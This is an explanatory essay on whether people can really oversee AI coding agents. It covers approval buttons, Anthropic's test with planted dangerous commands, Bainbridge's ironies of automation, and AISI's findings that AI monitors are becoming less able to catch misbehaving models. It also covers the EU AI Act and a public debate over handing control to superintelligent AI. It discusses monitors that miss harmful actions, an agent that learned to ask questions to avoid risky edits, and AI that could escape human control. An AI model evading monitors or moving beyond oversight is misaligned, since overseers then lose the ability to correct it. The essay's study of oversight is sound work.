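Effective human authority depends on four conditions. People need information that would reveal a problem with what the AI is doing, and the competence to judge that information and choose a better action. They also need enough time to act before the harm becomes permanent, and the power to change or stop what the AI is doing without consequences they can't bear.

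### What an approval button leaves out

Suppose Leila, who handles marketing for a small shop, asks a coding agent to tidy the customer database. The agent asks for permission to run a script called cleanup.sh and shows her two buttons, Allow and Deny.

| Condition | What Leila has | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The name of the script | A message that it will delete 4,200 customer records that have no backup |
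| Competence | She cannot read the script and does not know which records the shop must keep | A colleague who knows the database |
| Time | This is the sixtieth request of the afternoon, and her newsletter goes out at five | Fewer requests, and a copy of the data that she could restore next week |
| Power | Deny stops the script | She already has this |

If the script deletes the wrong records, the shop can blame Leila for approving it, even though she had no way to recognise the mistake. Fixing one condition may not be enough, because even with a clear warning she would still be guessing if she didn't know which records matter. If each condition held in 90 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 66 percent.

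According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people would catch a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

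An automated classifier, which checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89.0 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent. But the testers had no projects of their own at stake and may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it wanted customers to adopt. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not make people safer, but points out that the classifier let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

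People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and it is easy to change because the work has not started. Users may also have more opinions about plans. People can also set rules in advance about what the agent may never do, such as sending code outside the company. A rule only covers dangers its author foresaw, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

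### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

People have difficulty staying competent once a machine does the routine work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation because the operator usually has to deal with an unusual problem, but operators get less practice when the machine handles ordinary operation.

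Suppose an operator used to deal with 1,000 faults a year, of which 10 were serious. If a system takes over the 990 routine faults, the operator has only 10 chances a year to practise, all of them on serious faults. Someone who ran the plant by hand for twenty years may manage for a while. Bainbridge was concerned that early automated plants relied on the skills of such people, and that later generations of operators would never acquire those skills. The recent studies of AI and skill are too short or too uncertain to show how quickly skills are lost.

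Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act without that knowledge. Watching the displays all day is a poor substitute, because even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a screen on which little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers may require operators to log readings, but people can write them down without taking them in.

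Checking an automatic system's decisions is difficult. A company installs the system because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it decides correctly. If the system uses more data than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control is too risky. Since nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, training should cover general ways of solving problems as well as specific emergencies. Automatic systems should also fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a slowly growing leak, for instance, can hide it until it is too large to control. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because they give people the least practice. The bus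 company could provide a modest amount of manual practice by having someone plan one Sunday service by hand each season.

A programmer can usually stop an AI agent and spend an hour reading its work, while a reactor operator may have to respond to a fault within seconds. Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, but the extra time helps only if the programmer can still understand the code.

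### From approving to monitoring

Data from coding agents show how people supervise when the AI does most of the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20 percent (under 50 sessions) | Over 40 percent (by 750 sessions) |
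| Turns that the user interrupts | 5 percent (around 10 sessions) | About 9 percent |

A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. If that is right, people keep their authority and use it more efficiently.

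The same figures could also mean, less reassuringly, that experienced users check less and give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often and so lead to more interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain part of the increase. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often; they still leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted.

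A hypothetical example shows why interruption rates cannot settle this question. In it, users interrupt only to correct errors, and errors they catch when approving actions are left out.

| Per 100 turns | New user | Experienced user who monitors better | Experienced user with harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that go wrong | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Share of errors the user catches | 50 percent | 90 percent | 30 percent |

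Two experienced users can both interrupt 9 percent of turns even though one has become a much better supervisor and the other a worse one. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many errors each user missed, which Anthropic's data do not include.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people provided missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Others interrupted because they already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. The comparison also mixes changes in people with differences between them, because users who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The product required manual approval by default, so some users may have switched to automatic approval only because they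 discovered the setting.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because the classifier tended to overestimate human involvement. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared irreversible, so people usually had some time to correct mistakes, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

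### Later figures

Automatic approval has since become more common. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks off, and that month it started making classifier-based approval the default for most individual and team plans. Because of that change, future increases in automatic approval will be even weaker evidence that people trust the agent. The August experiment planted known dangers, as a good test should, but only in approval requests, so it provides evidence that step-by-step approval works badly but does not show whether monitoring is effective.

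People can probably read only a small part of an agent's work. In Anthropic's June study, the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, including code and commands. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, but the median turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds. Supervisors therefore have to choose what to look at, and choosing well requires knowledge of the subject.

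That knowledge seems to matter most when something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success in 15 percent and novices in 4 percent. Novices abandoned 19 percent of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The comparison accounts for the type and value of the task. But Claude rated the users' expertise, and it may have rated users as more expert because their sessions went well.

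### When the AI asks first

An agent can also stop on its own. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13 percent) or to get approval before acting (11 percent).

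When an agent asks its supervisor a good question, it meets two of the four conditions. The supervisor learns of a decision they might never have noticed, and the work waits until they answer. If the agent asks Leila whether to delete the records of customers who have not ordered for three years, she can answer without reading any code.

But this protection depends on the AI recognising its own uncertainty, and an agent that is confidently wrong will not stop to ask. An agent that offers two approaches may also leave out a better third, and a user who knows little about the subject will probably pick from the list. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and Cursor's agent learned to ask questions to avoid making risky edits. Counting questions is therefore no better a measure of oversight than counting interruptions. Researchers would have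 to check whether the agent asked before it made serious mistakes.

### Information that supervisors may lose

Developers increasingly use one AI to monitor another, partly because people cannot check everything an agent does. The monitor reviews the agent's actions, the reasoning text it writes while planning them, or both. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system when it misbehaves (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in frontier models, some faster than expected.

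Even a supervisor with the skill, time and power to stop an agent has no reason to do so if the monitor misses a harmful action and the report looks ordinary. The problem resembles Bainbridge's alarm that fails without anyone noticing. Supervisors can rely less on the agent's own account by running independent tests, keeping records that the agent cannot alter and limiting what it can access. They can also plant known problems to see how many the monitor detects.

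AISI's results do not show how often monitors mislead supervisors in everyday work. A weakening property may also still be strong enough for many uses. Monitoring during use is only one form of oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists two others: auditing a model before deployment and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigation can improve the next system, but it comes too late to stop the action that caused the incident.

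### Rules that test understanding

Some institutions have begun to ask for evidence that the responsible person understands the work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, requires a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the requirement was added because AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field, and authors who do this may be unable to answer basic questions at the conference.

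STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains, on camera, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the technical difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

An author's name on a paper, like Leila's click, shows only that someone accepted responsibility. The video tests competence more directly, but imperfectly, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and a recording allows no follow-up questions. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow expects the rule to confirm that at least one author understands the paper, but worries that it could disadvantage non-native English speakers.

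Checking understanding also takes time. STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If every video lasts 25 minutes, watching them all once would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That seems manageable, though it comes on top of reading the papers.

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

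These articles cover information, competence and power. They do not list time as a separate requirement, although oversight could hardly be effective without it. A recruiter who has to approve 400 rankings in one morning might meet all the listed requirements and still not have time to check them properly. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action, which leaves room for the kind of monitoring Anthropic favours. Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to intervene, because requiring approval for each step can slow work down without making it safer. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment with the testers supports the argument.

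The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Regulators therefore have little experience of deciding what counts as effective oversight under the Act.

### Should people ever hand over decisions?

All these measures assume that people should keep authority over AI. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should still keep it once AI is far more capable than they are. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

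The argument for handing control to AI starts from safety. If self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, insisting on human drivers means more people die. Supporters apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters, where they argue that refusing to hand over control could become irrational or even unethical. Mills quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of giving AI "life-critical" decisions. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

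Critics fear that handing some decisions to AI will lead step by step to losing control of all of them. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future. Altman had warned the UN Security Council in September that autonomous systems could make decisions people no longer understand or control (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

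Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said autocracy would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently, and that AI should likewise remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also named cases where automation may need to slow or stop, including severe job disruption and AI that develops its successors without adequate human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

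Amodei accused rival executives of using phrases about human control as slogans while building much the same products. According to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The public positions are closer than the argument suggests, since Amodei, Wang and Altman all say people should keep control of society's direction. They have said less about how people would keep the knowledge and time to exercise that control.

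Distinguishing between performing a task and governing is useful, but a single system can do both. Suppose an AI dispatches a region's ambulances. Sending the nearest one is a task, and a faster decision may save a life. But over a year, thousands of these decisions determine how much longer people in remote villages wait than people in the city. As with the bus timetable, residents could set a maximum waiting time and leave the rest to the AI, as long as someone independent checks the waiting times and can have the system changed.

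On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He warned that AI could be close to improving itself without human direction, a concern Amodei shares. Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would especially help with the information condition.

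One argument for a permanent rule of human control is that people may be unable to take control back from a system that has become much more capable than they are. The main drawback is that human control could prevent AI from making some decisions better and saving lives. This drawback is smaller if control means setting the terms of delegation and being able to end it, instead of approving every decision. Governments could test whether they can still end it by running an essential service without its AI for a day. If an ambulance service could not cope, the government would still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but doing so might lead to deaths.
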